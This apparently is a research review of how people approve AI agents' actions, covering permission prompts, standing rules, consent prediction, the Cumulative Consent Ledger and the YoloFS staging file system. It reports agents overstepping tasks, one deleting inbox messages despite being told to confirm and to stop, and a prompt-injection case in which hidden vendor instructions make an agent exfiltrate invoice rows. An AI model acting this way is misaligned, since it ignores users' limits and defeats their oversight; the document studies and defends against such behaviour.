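The correct answer is "Permanently deleted". If the woman chooses anything else, the software can correct her, show the other affected files and ask about a different one. It can also offer to move the files to an archive folder. A correct answer is better evidence of informed consent than a click on Allow, although someone who guesses will be right a quarter of the time.

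She also learns from the question, because it names a file she might not have thought of, so the choice of file matters. The software has no way to identify the lease as important, but it could choose files that look unlike the rest, such as the only scanned document among dozens of installers. In Davidov's case, a trial run that detected the deletion would have led to a question about a family photograph.

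Answering a question might take about 20 seconds, although nobody has measured this. A person who sees 50 permission prompts a day would spend about 17 minutes answering a question on each, or about two hours if each exchange were as long as the spoken one in the surgical trial. If the software asked only before permanent deletions and similarly serious actions, perhaps twice a day, answering would take about 40 seconds a day. People would also be less likely to answer out of habit if the questions were rare.

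Even rare questions could make people too cautious. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study of interfaces that forced people to think before accepting an AI's advice. People using these interfaces accepted wrong advice less often, but also right advice.

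## Standing rules tested with 113 people outside the software industry

An approver who is tired of permission prompts could set standing rules in advance instead. If she rules that the agent must never spend money, she doesn't have to read a prompt for each purchase or risk approving one without reading it. In August 2026, Yan tested whether such rules protect people outside the software industry better than prompts do. People who set rules let through more overreach than people who approved actions one at a time, mainly because most of their rules told the agent to ask for permission.

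Separate software has to check each action against the standing rules before the action runs, because a language model can fail to follow an instruction. Yan recalls a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Lemkin's agent similarly acted despite his freeze.

### Eighteen actions in one day

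Yan recruited US residents aged 18 to 90 through the online research service UserTesting and excluded people who worked in the software industry. A scientist who programs could still have taken part, so some participants may have been programmers. Each person received $10 for about 11 minutes. Yan registered the analysis and the exclusion criteria in advance, and 113 people remained after the exclusions.

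All 113 people supervised the same scripted assistant through a simulated day. It sorted an inbox and calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon and finished the travel plans in the evening. Eleven of its 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for these tasks. The other seven were overreach. For example, the assistant tried to permanently delete an old work timesheet and to read the user's bank transactions.

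Everyone saw the same plain description of each action, such as "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip", along with the amount, recipient or data involved. The technical name of the software tool appeared only if a participant opened a small information panel. The three groups differed in who made each decision, and when:

- **Approving every action (34 people).** Participants chose Allow or Deny for all 18 actions.
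- **Automated review (44 people).** Before the study, a Claude model had compared each action with the user's task. It let eight actions run and sent the other ten to the participant.
- **Standing rules (35 people).** Before the day began, participants chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The form had no default answers. Five actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

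Unlike automated reviewers in commercial products, this one could not block anything. It sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, so this group's results also reflect human decisions. If it had blocked every uncertain case, it would have stopped all seven, but also three actions the user needed, including the airport ride.

### How the overreach got through

| | Approving every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
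|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, rule setters blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, which means they let through about 1.4 more overreaching actions per person. They also blocked about 15 points less than the automated review group, but this difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through.

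The 35 rule setters wrote 140 rules. They chose "ask" for 114, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the rule setters chose "ask" for all four categories. The assistant attempted 245 overreach actions in this group. The "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 run, and the "ask" rules sent 199 to the participants, who approved 133. So participants approved about nine in ten of the overreach actions that ran when asked about them individually.

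Rule setters saw about 40 percent fewer prompts than people who approved every action. They saved an average of 13 seconds, but that difference could easily be due to chance. They spent about 98 seconds answering prompts, which leaves about 31 seconds for setting the rules. Yan expects the saving to grow over time, because people would set the rules only once.

Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between the groups. A company that judged its permission settings by how much control users said they felt would therefore have missed the difference in protection.

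### Why most people chose "ask"

Three of the four categories included both necessary actions and overreach. A "never" rule for sending or publishing would have stopped two unwanted actions, a phone call and a public post, but also three messages the user needed to send. Rule setters didn't know what the assistant would do that day, so they had good reason not to rule out whole categories. The few "never" rules they set blocked 11 necessary actions.

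Mixed categories don't fully explain the choice, though. Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would not have blocked anything legitimate, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". They could not have known in advance that both actions would be overreach. But everyone had answered two questions about each category before the study's main task. In 22 cases, a rule setter had given the same firm answer, "never" or "do it automatically", to both questions, yet the person set the matching rule in only half of those cases.

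People may like to make the final decision themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) reports a survey on 45 everyday and professional tasks, answered by 289 US adults who had used AI. In their written answers, participants often wanted an agent to do much of the work while they kept some oversight or the final decision. An "ask" rule fits that preference, but it protects them no better than the decision they make when the prompt appears.

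An "ask" rule also authorizes nothing; it postpones a decision that "allow" and "never" rules settle in advance. Yan describes this as the difference between expressing a preference and committing to a rule, and suggests showing people examples of the prompts an "ask" rule will produce, with an estimate of how many to expect.

"Allow" has a different weakness. In O'Neill's terms, someone who allows "delete something" has consented only under a very broad description, which covers both a duplicate itinerary and the only copy of a timesheet. Yan suggests narrower rules based on the recipient, amount, purpose or type of data, but these can still allow too much. Any spending limit high enough for the $35 airport ride would also have allowed either the $12 insurance or the $25 lounge pass, both unwanted. A rule that named the taxi company would have worked better.

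### What the approvals mean

No group saw raw commands, so the experiment didn't measure how much translating them into plain language helps. Even with plain-language descriptions, people who reviewed every action allowed 40 percent of the overreach.

They still did much better than chance. They allowed 94 percent of the necessary actions, and the gap between their approval rates for necessary actions and overreach was about 54 percentage points. For Anthropic's 1,053 testers, who saw commands, the gap was at most about 14 points. The tasks differed too much to credit plain language for the difference. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long coding session, whereas more than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were overreach, which gave participants more reason to stay alert.

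The opening questions may have alerted them too. Five of the eight described an assistant acting without being asked, for example by deleting an old record "that you didn't ask it to touch". The later prompts described only what the assistant was about to do, so participants had to remember whether it was part of the task.

Some approvals were probably considered choices. Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the task, even if the user might welcome it. The table shows how often people approved each one when they saw a prompt:

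| Overreach action | Approving every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
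| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Almost everyone allowed the airport call, which is cheap and arguably helpful. Without it, the approval rate for overreach among people asked to approve every action falls from 40 to 32 percent. A third of them allowed the permanent loss of a timesheet, which is harder to explain. Some rule setters also contradicted themselves. In 56 cases, a rule setter was asked to approve a kind of overreach that she had said the assistant should never do on its own, and she approved it in 24. These rule setters may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may not have thought about it. Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons.

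The table's last column exaggerates the effect of the rules. People with a "never" rule didn't see a prompt, so those who did were probably more willing to approve. Counting everyone removes this bias. For private messages, 17 rule setters approved the prompt and two had allowed access in advance, so the assistant read the messages of 19 out of 35 people, or 54 percent, which is still well above 35 percent. Across all seven actions, 60 percent of the overreaching actions ran in the standing rules group, compared with 40 percent among people who approved every action.

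The later recruitment doesn't explain the difference either. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people only for the standing rules group because it was small. Among the 94 people from the first round, rule setters blocked 25 points less overreach than people who approved every action. Only 16 of the 94 were rule setters, so the true difference could plausibly be from about 10 to 40 points.

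It isn't clear why rule setters approved so much. Seeing fewer prompts can't be the whole reason, because the automated review group saw about as few and refused more. Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the danger and made the prompts seem like a formality, but nobody has tested this.

The money, messages and timesheet were also imaginary, and people might guard their own bank records more carefully. But real users would see these prompts for months instead of minutes, and research on habituation suggests they would pay less attention to them over time.

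### Turning tools into consequences

A rule about deleting works only if the software can tell which actions delete things. Yan built a program to do this for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to use outside services. Each service offers the agent a set of tools, such as one for sending email, and provides a name, a description and a list of inputs for each. Yan's program sits between the agent and the service and works as follows:

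1. When the agent requests the list of tools, the program sends each tool's name, description and inputs to a Claude model.
2. The model labels what the tool can do, such as delete, send or spend. It also labels any sensitive data the tool handles and whether the tool affects anyone besides the user. The program stores these labels.
3. When the agent tries to use a tool, the program finds the user's rules for its labels and applies the strictest one.
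4. If no rule fits, or the model was unsure of the labels, the program asks the user.

To test the program, three people independently labelled 120 tools, a set that deliberately included ambiguous and risky ones. Yan used 20 to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 for the test. The model's action labels exactly matched the people's for 69 percent of the test tools, and its main action matched theirs for 90 percent.

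Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The program failed to block 14 percent of the tools that the rule should have stopped, and it wrongly blocked 4 percent of the others. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced the missed tools to 11 percent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 percent. This helped only a little because the model was rarely uncertain, even when it was wrong. When Yan ran it ten times on ten difficult tools, the action labels for five of the tools changed between runs, so two people with the same rule could get different protection.

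These errors did not affect the experiment with 113 people, because Yan had set and checked the category of every action beforehand. In a real product, they would add to the overreach that users approve. Yan also didn't test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, which a malicious service could easily write.

The approach is poorly suited to agents that run code. The labels cover everything a tool can do, not what it will do in a particular use. That is adequate for a tool that only sends email, but a coding agent may do most of its work through a single tool that runs commands. That tool can list the files in the downloads folder, delete the lease or upload it somewhere. If the model labels the tool "delete", a rule against deletion also stops the agent from listing files. If the model labels it only "run code", the rule doesn't stop the `find` command. Yan acknowledges that the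 program can't separate safe from risky uses of such tools and proposes examining the details of each use. For a shell command, that means working out its effects, which is the original problem.

### Predicting the user's answer

If people won't commit to rules, software could try to infer their preferences from earlier choices. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this for data sharing. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data a tool requested, participants could share it or refuse, either just this time or always. A language model then predicted each person's choices from their other answers, their background and attitude to privacy, and the choices of similar people.

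The predictions were right 85.1 percent of the time. Always guessing "share" would have been right 69 percent of the time, because participants had agreed to share in that proportion of the test cases. Without any of a person's earlier choices, the model scored 66.9 percent, slightly worse than that guess. Including the person's choices on one to four earlier requests raised the figure to about 78 percent. When the system answered only if it was very confident, it was right 94.4 percent of the time but covered only about a quarter of the requests. Without that confidence requirement, it would have shared 15.2 percent of the data that people had said never to share.

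Wu and colleagues also used only the "always" and "never" answers in the test, which left out people who hadn't made up their minds. Even when the task needed the data, more than half of the answers applied to only one occasion, much like the "ask" rules in Yan's experiment. The accuracy figures therefore don't cover the cases in which people most wanted to decide for themselves.

Earlier choices can also be mistakes. Some requests in the study were for data the task didn't need, and when participants wrongly believed it was necessary, they shared it 78 percent of the time. A system that learns from these choices will predict them accurately and repeat the mistake. It will also learn from clicks people made because they were tired, as Salerno and colleagues warn.

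Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, asked smartphone users to describe their privacy preferences in a short written statement instead of inferring them from clicks. A model then used each statement to decide whether apps could access data such as the user's contacts or location. When its decision differed from a user's, the researchers showed the user the model's decision and reasons, and users preferred the model's choice 49 percent of the time. This suggests that a person's first click is a poor guide to what they want on reflection, though some users may have given in to a persuasive explanation. Following the statements closely also made the model's decisions less safe, because people tend to grant too much access.

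### Whether a predicted choice is consent

Medicine has a similar debate about unconscious patients. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp et al., 2024) proposes a language model that would predict which treatment such a patient would choose. The paper describes one view on which respecting the patient's autonomy just means choosing what she would have chosen. Critics reply that it also matters how someone reaches that choice.

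Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, argue that even a very accurate prediction of a patient's wishes carries less weight than an advance directive, a document in which the patient sets out those wishes beforehand. They quote the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who call advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who signs one makes a decision, whereas a prediction is only evidence of what she would have decided.

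A standing rule of "never" or "allow" resembles an advance directive and, like many directives, can be too vague for the case at hand. If software predicts that a user would approve an action, the prediction is evidence of what she would decide, but she hasn't authorized the action. Guessing is also harder to justify here than in medicine because a computer user, unlike an unconscious patient, can usually answer, though asking her too often has drawbacks.

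Predicted refusals are easier to defend than predicted approvals. Morel and Fischer-Hübner (2023), in *Automating privacy decisions*, point out that European data protection law requires a clear statement or affirmative action for consent. They conclude that software can't validly consent for a user by itself but may lawfully refuse for her. The law concerns personal data, not deleted files, but the same asymmetry applies to an agent. The user loses some time if the software wrongly predicts a refusal, and she can overrule it, but she may lose the lease if it wrongly predicts an approval.

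Knowingly turning on a predictor can still be a valid waiver, as with automated review. *Automated Informed Consent* (Andreotta and Lundgren, 2024) raises further concerns about software that consents on people's behalf. Such software might leave people less competent to make these decisions online, and it might make it less clear who is responsible for the result.

Software could instead use its prediction to suggest a rule and let the user decide. In Yan's example, after a user repeatedly approves messages to one person, the software offers to allow future messages to that person but keeps asking about new recipients. If the user accepts, she makes a real decision based on a narrow description she can understand.

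She also needs to be able to change her mind. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems for setting agents' permissions and found that only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Two others changed their rules based on the user's choices without letting her prevent or reverse the change. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a woman who stops an agent from deleting her lease may still want it to delete the old installers.

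## Approval requests that state the consequence

A user can state a restriction clearly and still approve a breach of it, because a permission prompt normally describes only the agent's next step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, designed and tested a prompt that instead states the combined result of the agent's earlier steps and its next one.

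### The invoice example

In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an outside auditor. An attacker has hidden instructions in a vendor's note that the agent reads, and these lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

If the user presses Allow, the auditor receives the invoice rows, which the user had ruled out. Yet nothing in this request looks wrong, because the agent is allowed to send files, the user chose the auditor herself, and `report.csv` is an ordinary name.

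Plain language doesn't solve this problem. "Send report.csv to your auditor" is clear, and it is true whether the file contains only the totals, as the user instructed, or the invoices. The request reads the same in both cases, so a user who sees only this last step can't tell which one she is approving, however carefully she reads. The consequence categories in Yan's standing rules wouldn't separate the cases either, because the agent sends something in both. In O'Neill's terms, the user consents to "send the auditor the report" but not to "send the auditor the invoices".

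A preview of the attachment would help here, because the user could see whether it contained a long list of invoices or just a few totals. It would help less with a restriction on where information comes from, such as an instruction to take nothing from the payroll folder, because she couldn't tell which folder a figure in the report came from.

Deletions can go wrong in the same way. In the downloads folder example, the agent might ask to move some old documents, including the lease, into a folder called "Old". An hour later, it might ask to delete "Old" to free space. The woman could reasonably allow both, although together they destroy the lease.

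The agent may not warn the approver about a harmful action. *SEAM* (2026) reports that agents refuse to cause a harm when someone states it, but carry it out when the only evidence of it is on the screens they are working with. In an experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2026), only 8.6 percent of 303 participants noticed that an agent had been manipulated.

Even an approver that reads code fluently can misjudge a request if it can't see the consequence. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, used a language model as the approver and gave it 102 dangerous tasks, each with a harmless twin. Each pair shared the same request and command and differed only in the code that the command ran. When the model saw the conversation and the command, it blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless twins, and 17.6 percent of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. The researchers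 then ran each command in an isolated environment and gave the model a report of what had changed. With the report, the model blocked only 1 percent of the harmless twins, and 7.8 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

A report on a single command still wouldn't show the problem with the invoices, because that problem depends on how an earlier step relates to the user's restriction. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could split a harmful change across several commands that each look harmless.

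### How the Cumulative Consent Ledger works

To answer the invoice request, the user needs to know what she allowed, exactly what is about to happen, and how earlier steps connect the two. An ordinary prompt shows her only part of what is about to happen. A complete log contains all three, but she has to find the relevant entries and put them together. Hossain and colleagues' alternative, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, does this for her.

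The ledger starts with a record of what the agent did, including the files and recipients involved and the effects. The software makes this record without relying on the agent's account, which may be mistaken or manipulated.

The software also tracks each file's ancestry, meaning the sources from which it derives. When the agent reads some sources and writes a new file, the file inherits the ancestry of all of them. If the agent writes the file z′ from the sources z₁ to zₖ, the rule is:

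L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

L stands for a file's ancestry, ∪ combines the sources, and ⊇ means "includes at least". So `report.csv` has the raw invoice rows in its ancestry, and so would a renamed copy or a slide made from it.

The ancestry rule is deliberately cautious, because a file inherits any source the agent read, even if the agent used none of it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) explains that data is hard to track through language models because they paraphrase and combine what they read, and any label attached to the original can get lost. The rule doesn't require the new text to resemble the old.

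But caution creates another difficulty, because the permitted totals also come from the raw rows. Judged only by their source data, the file the user wanted and the file she prohibited look the same. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe this difficulty in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, for systems that label data as secret or public. Anything derived from a secret becomes secret too, so the labels can quickly become too restrictive. A person can lower a label, which is called declassification, but the researchers left this option out of their own agent because they thought that whether to release private information depends on the situation, so people should judge each action. The ledger addresses the difficulty by checking how the agent made the file as well as what went into it, so that adding up the rows can count as permitted and copying them as forbidden.

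Before an action with outside consequences, the software compares its combined effect with the user's restriction. Let P be the restriction, S the recorded state of the work, a the proposed action and Φ(S, a) the combined effect. The software gives one of three verdicts:

| Verdict V(P, S, a) | Condition |
|---|---|
| U (unknown) | The record of the steps behind a is incomplete |
| B (violation) | The record is complete, and Φ(S, a) breaks P |
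| A (allowed) | The record is complete, and Φ(S, a) does not break P |

In the invoice example, P is "summary totals only" and Φ(S, a) is "send the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows", so the verdict is B. If a program had created the file and the software could not detect what that program read, the verdict would be U. Keeping U separate prevents missing evidence from counting as evidence of safety.

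The screen shows the user's original restriction at the top, in her own words, with the file's history and the exact tool, file and recipient below it. The sentence "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" appears just above the buttons, followed by another explaining that the agent would send the attachment to the approved auditor. The user can open the recorded events that support this.

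The screen doesn't show whether the action breaks her restriction, so she has to compare the statement with the restriction herself. A product could state the conflict directly, for example: "You asked for totals only. This file contains the individual invoices."

An approval covers only the details on the screen, and the software checks again if they change. Similarly, the rules in *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* require payment companies to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and to tie the authentication code to both. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) extends the idea to changes in circumstances. If a user approves payment of an invoice and someone then blocks the vendor, the old approval no longer authorizes the payment.

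The ledger can find a violation only if it has a restriction to check against, and Hossain and colleagues assume that the user supplies one with the task. Turning the user's words into something software can check is difficult. Michael and Roesner found that none of the 21 proposed permission systems they reviewed combined little work for the user, precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement.

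People also forget to mention things. The woman with the downloads folder never told the agent to keep her lease, so the verdict on deleting "Old" would be A. But she would still learn what she needs to know if the agent stated that the folder contains `Lease.pdf`, which it moved there an hour ago.

### Eighty volunteers and four interfaces

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger with 80 unpaid volunteers from social media communities. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces to answer 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which makes 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, online documents and purchasing. Each interface added to or rearranged the information in the one before:

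| Interface | What it showed | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | The user's restriction and all earlier events as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
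| Ledger | The same facts as the log, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

People with more information became better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, not just more suspicious. From the ordinary prompt to the ledger, the approval rate fell by about 31 points for unsafe requests but only about 6 for legitimate ones, so the gap between the two rates grew from 37 to 62 points.

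Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last two rows compare the log and the ledger, which present the same facts, so any difference between them should come from how the ledger arranges those facts. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After statistical adjustment, the ledger's rate was 7.9 percentage points lower, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The arrangement may well help, but the study can't establish that it does. The differences in comprehension and legitimate approvals are also uncertain, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance.

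Participants took twice as long to answer with the ledger as with the ordinary prompt and found the work much more demanding, though they answered about five seconds faster than with the log.

The ledger also didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. If the agent copies invoice rows into a spreadsheet, makes a chart from it and puts the chart in a presentation, one sentence may be too short to explain the connection. The researchers suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation for these cases.

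The researchers collected no personal data, so the number of volunteers who could program is unknown. The results may well apply to non-programmers, because the tasks were ordinary office work and the statements were in words, but the researchers couldn't confirm this without that data. They also didn't test raw commands, since even the ordinary prompt described the action.

The study may also have made the ordinary prompt look worse than it is. The first two interfaces left out the user's restriction, and participants were reviewing work for an imaginary user. A real user would have written the restriction herself and might still remember it when the request appeared.

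Research on warnings gives some independent support for stating consequences. Haddad, Sauer and colleagues (2020), in *Gaming Tasks as a Method for Studying the Impact of Warning Messages*, report a consensus that a good warning names the hazard, the consequences of ignoring it and a way to avoid it. They varied the wording of warnings about harmful websites in a shopping game. Explicit wording made people more cautious, while changing the headline word or adding a picture of eyes had no significant effect. However, all 35 participants were male students at one university, and greater caution does not show that people can tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

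### Ten unsafe requests in a thousand

Half the requests in the ledger study were unsafe, which is far more than most users would ever see. Suppose instead that an office receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are unsafe and 990 are legitimate. If people approved them at the same rates and took the median time for each, the results would be roughly as follows:

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Reading time |
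|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 5.5 | 82 | 4.5 hours |
| Detailed prompt | 4.3 | 99 | 6.5 hours |
| Chronological log | 3.3 | 124 | 10.7 hours |
| Ledger | 2.4 | 140 | 9.2 hours |

Compared with the ordinary prompt, the ledger stops about three more unsafe requests, but it also leads people to refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and doubles the reading time. In the study, people answered correctly 81 percent of the time with the ledger and 68 percent with the ordinary prompt. Here the ordinary prompt does better, with 91 percent correct against 86 percent for the ledger, because nearly all the requests are legitimate.

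Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unsafe request can do. Refusing 58 legitimate requests might add an hour or two of rephrasing and resubmitting, plus nearly five extra hours of reading. A company would probably accept that to keep three sets of confidential records from going to the wrong people, but not to prevent three badly named files.

People would probably behave differently if unsafe requests were rare, but the calculation assumes they wouldn't. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when 10 percent did, and 30 percent when 1 percent did. Approving requests is a different task, but if rarity has the same effect there, the office would approve more than 2.4 unsafe requests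 with the ledger. It might also refuse fewer than 140 legitimate ones, since people who rarely see a problem have less reason to suspect one.

Planting extra targets can reduce these misses. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed known targets into a search task and told people afterwards whether they had found them. Participants then found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. But the benefit depended on how often the planted targets resembled the real ones. An employer that planted fake invoice leaks among its approval requests might therefore train people to notice invoice leaks but few other problems.

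### How often the software finds the violation

The volunteers saw only correct statements, so Hossain and colleagues tested the software behind the ledger separately. At 120 points where an agent was about to break a restriction, the software detected 107 violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. At 120 matching points where the action was legitimate, it raised 5 false alarms and returned "unknown" for 2.

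The software detected 38 of the 40 violations that were evident from the request itself (95%), but only 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps (86%). All 120 cases were variations on 24 scripted attacks, so they give less evidence than 120 different attacks would.

The researchers then removed parts of the software to see which ones mattered. Without the links between files and their sources, the software found 48 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without its record of accumulated effects, it found only 16. Without the user's restriction, it found 30, and false alarms tripled. A general list of risky actions therefore can't replace knowing what this user prohibited.

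The software can also block actions without asking anyone. In another test, it blocked every violation it detected and every "unknown" case. This reduced the number of runs in which two agents carried out unauthorized actions from 110 to 13, out of 240 runs containing an attack. It also slightly reduced the number of legitimate tasks they completed, from 214 to 206 out of 240. The agents ran on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and stronger agents may combine files in ways that are harder to follow.

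These results depend on a complete record. When the researchers withheld part of it, the software found only 51 of the 80 harder violations, and blocking "unknown" cases cut the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 76.7 percent. Records on an ordinary office computer could easily have gaps, for example if a script reads files that the software can't observe or the user pastes figures from another program.

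Hossain and colleagues suggest leaving clear cases to the software and asking people about uncertain ones. A cautious version would show the ledger for every suspected violation and every "unknown" case. Assuming the error rates for a complete record, the office with 1,000 requests would see about 67 prompts, roughly 9 of them for unsafe requests. If people answered these as they did in the study, about three unsafe requests would go ahead, including those the software never flagged. People would refuse about 8 legitimate requests instead of 140, and reading the prompts would take under 40 minutes.

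That estimate is probably optimistic about refusals, because a legitimate request that the software wrongly flags as a violation may look like one to the user too. But asking less often seems to save far more time than redesigning a prompt that appears for every action.

### When the statement is wrong

If the software failed to detect that `report.csv` contained raw rows, the user might see a message that the agent was about to send the auditor a summary. She could read this message carefully and correctly conclude that it matched her restriction, but still be wrong about what she was allowing.

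Her click would be effective consent to sending the totals, but not the rows. Reading more carefully wouldn't have helped her, so whoever supplied the statement is responsible for the mistake. In the invoice example, that is the software maker.

As with predicted choices, an overly cautious mistake does less damage. If the software mistakes the totals for raw rows, the user can check the file and ask again, but she can't recover leaked invoices.

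The user might check the evidence and still miss the mistake. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested their new Magentic-UI interface, participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed mistakes elsewhere. Hossain and colleagues insist that every statement link to its evidence, but they don't report how often the volunteers opened it.

Some statements are much easier to check than others. A user can confirm that a file contains invoice rows by opening it, but to confirm that it contains nothing she prohibited, she would have to check everything that went into it. A safer design would report what the software found and where its record has gaps, rather than give general assurances. For example, the screen could read, "We have no record of where the figures in the last column came from."

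Nobody has measured how often people would notice a wrong statement from the ledger, but Hossain and colleagues propose a study that would include deliberately wrong ones. The existing figures give a rough worst case if we assume that people would approve every unsafe request the software failed to flag and otherwise behave as they did in the study. If the software missed 7 violations in 120, as it did with a complete record, about 2.9 of 10 unsafe requests would go ahead, compared with 5.5 for the ordinary prompt. When attacks were designed to evade it, the software missed a quarter of the harder violations. At that rate, about 4.3 of 10 unsafe requests would go ahead, and the ledger would lose most of its advantage.

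## Holding changes for review and undo

The Cumulative Consent Ledger depends on software correctly describing what an agent is about to do. A user needs fewer such descriptions if the agent acts first and she then accepts or rejects the result. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this post-facto validation and argue that an outcome is often much easier to judge than the code that produces it. Because the outcome may be bad, they want users to be able to undo it. For actions that can't be undone, they propose limiting the possible damage, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it.

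Software can make an agent's file changes reversible in two ways. Staging keeps the changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. With undo, the agent changes the real files, and the software restores the earlier versions if the user objects. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that relies mainly on staging. A file system is the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files, so programs normally go through it to read or change them.

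### A build that looks for a private key

Zhong and colleagues return to their example of a `cargo build` in which a malicious library's script tries to read the user's SSH key and alter her command-line settings. With YoloFS, the agent can run the command without a permission prompt.

When the script opens the settings file to change it, YoloFS stages the change by copying the file to a separate store, and the script changes only the copy. If a program deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent but keeps the real one, whether the agent used `rm`, a line of Python or a program whose source code nobody can read. The agent and the programs it starts see the folder as though the changes had taken effect, so they can keep working while the user's real files stay unchanged.

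After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot of the staged files and shows the agent what the command changed and which accesses the user refused. In the example, the agent sees that building a program has altered the user's settings, recognises the attack, returns to the snapshot taken before the build and tries a different library. YoloFS also keeps the abandoned state in case going back was a mistake.

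Neither mechanism protects the key, because neither can undo a read. By default, YoloFS therefore asks for permission when a program tries to read a file in the user's home folder. The script waits while she answers a question such as "Read ~/.ssh/id_rsa?", and YoloFS refuses access if she doesn't answer in time. She can save her answer as a rule for that file or folder, and the rule applies to any command that later tries to open it. This rule is therefore much narrower than Codex's rule for `sed -i`.

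### Accepting or discarding the changes

When the agent has finished, the user can run `yolo review` to see the combined effect of the session. Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a malicious script that has made three changes:

- It has added a line to `~/.ssh/authorized_keys`, which would let an attacker log in to the computer.
- It has deleted `/var/log/audit/audit.log`, a security record.
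- It has renamed itself from `evil.sh` to `~/.bashrc`, so that it would run whenever the user opened a command line.

If she types `yolo abort`, YoloFS discards the staged changes and leaves her real files untouched. If she types `yolo commit`, it applies the changes to her real files, and she may then need a backup to reverse them. She can also decide later. The agent can't commit or discard anything itself.

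### Tests without any users

No people took part in the evaluation. Zhong and colleagues ran Claude Code with and without YoloFS, and a program answered the permission prompts.

Claude Code alone had failed 10 times on the 11 small projects with hidden damage. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of them. In one project, a program that was supposed to check code for faults deleted two files. The agent did not have the program's source code, but it saw the deletions in the list of changes, reasoned that "this seems unusual for a linting tool" and reversed them.

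In the other three projects, the agent accepted the damage. One script copied the project's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent treated as a normal part of the job. Another replaced the settings with defaults, and the agent judged the new contents "safe and expected". YoloFS had staged these changes too, so the real files were intact in all 11 projects. The researchers call the three cases user-correctable, meaning a user could have discarded the changes, but nobody tested whether one would. The changes looked reasonable to a model that reads code fluently. A person might still do better if she had information the model lacked, such as having spent a week adjusting those settings.

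The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were short. In a separate speed test, which included building the core of the Linux operating system, the final commit covered more than 100,000 files, a longer list than anyone would read.

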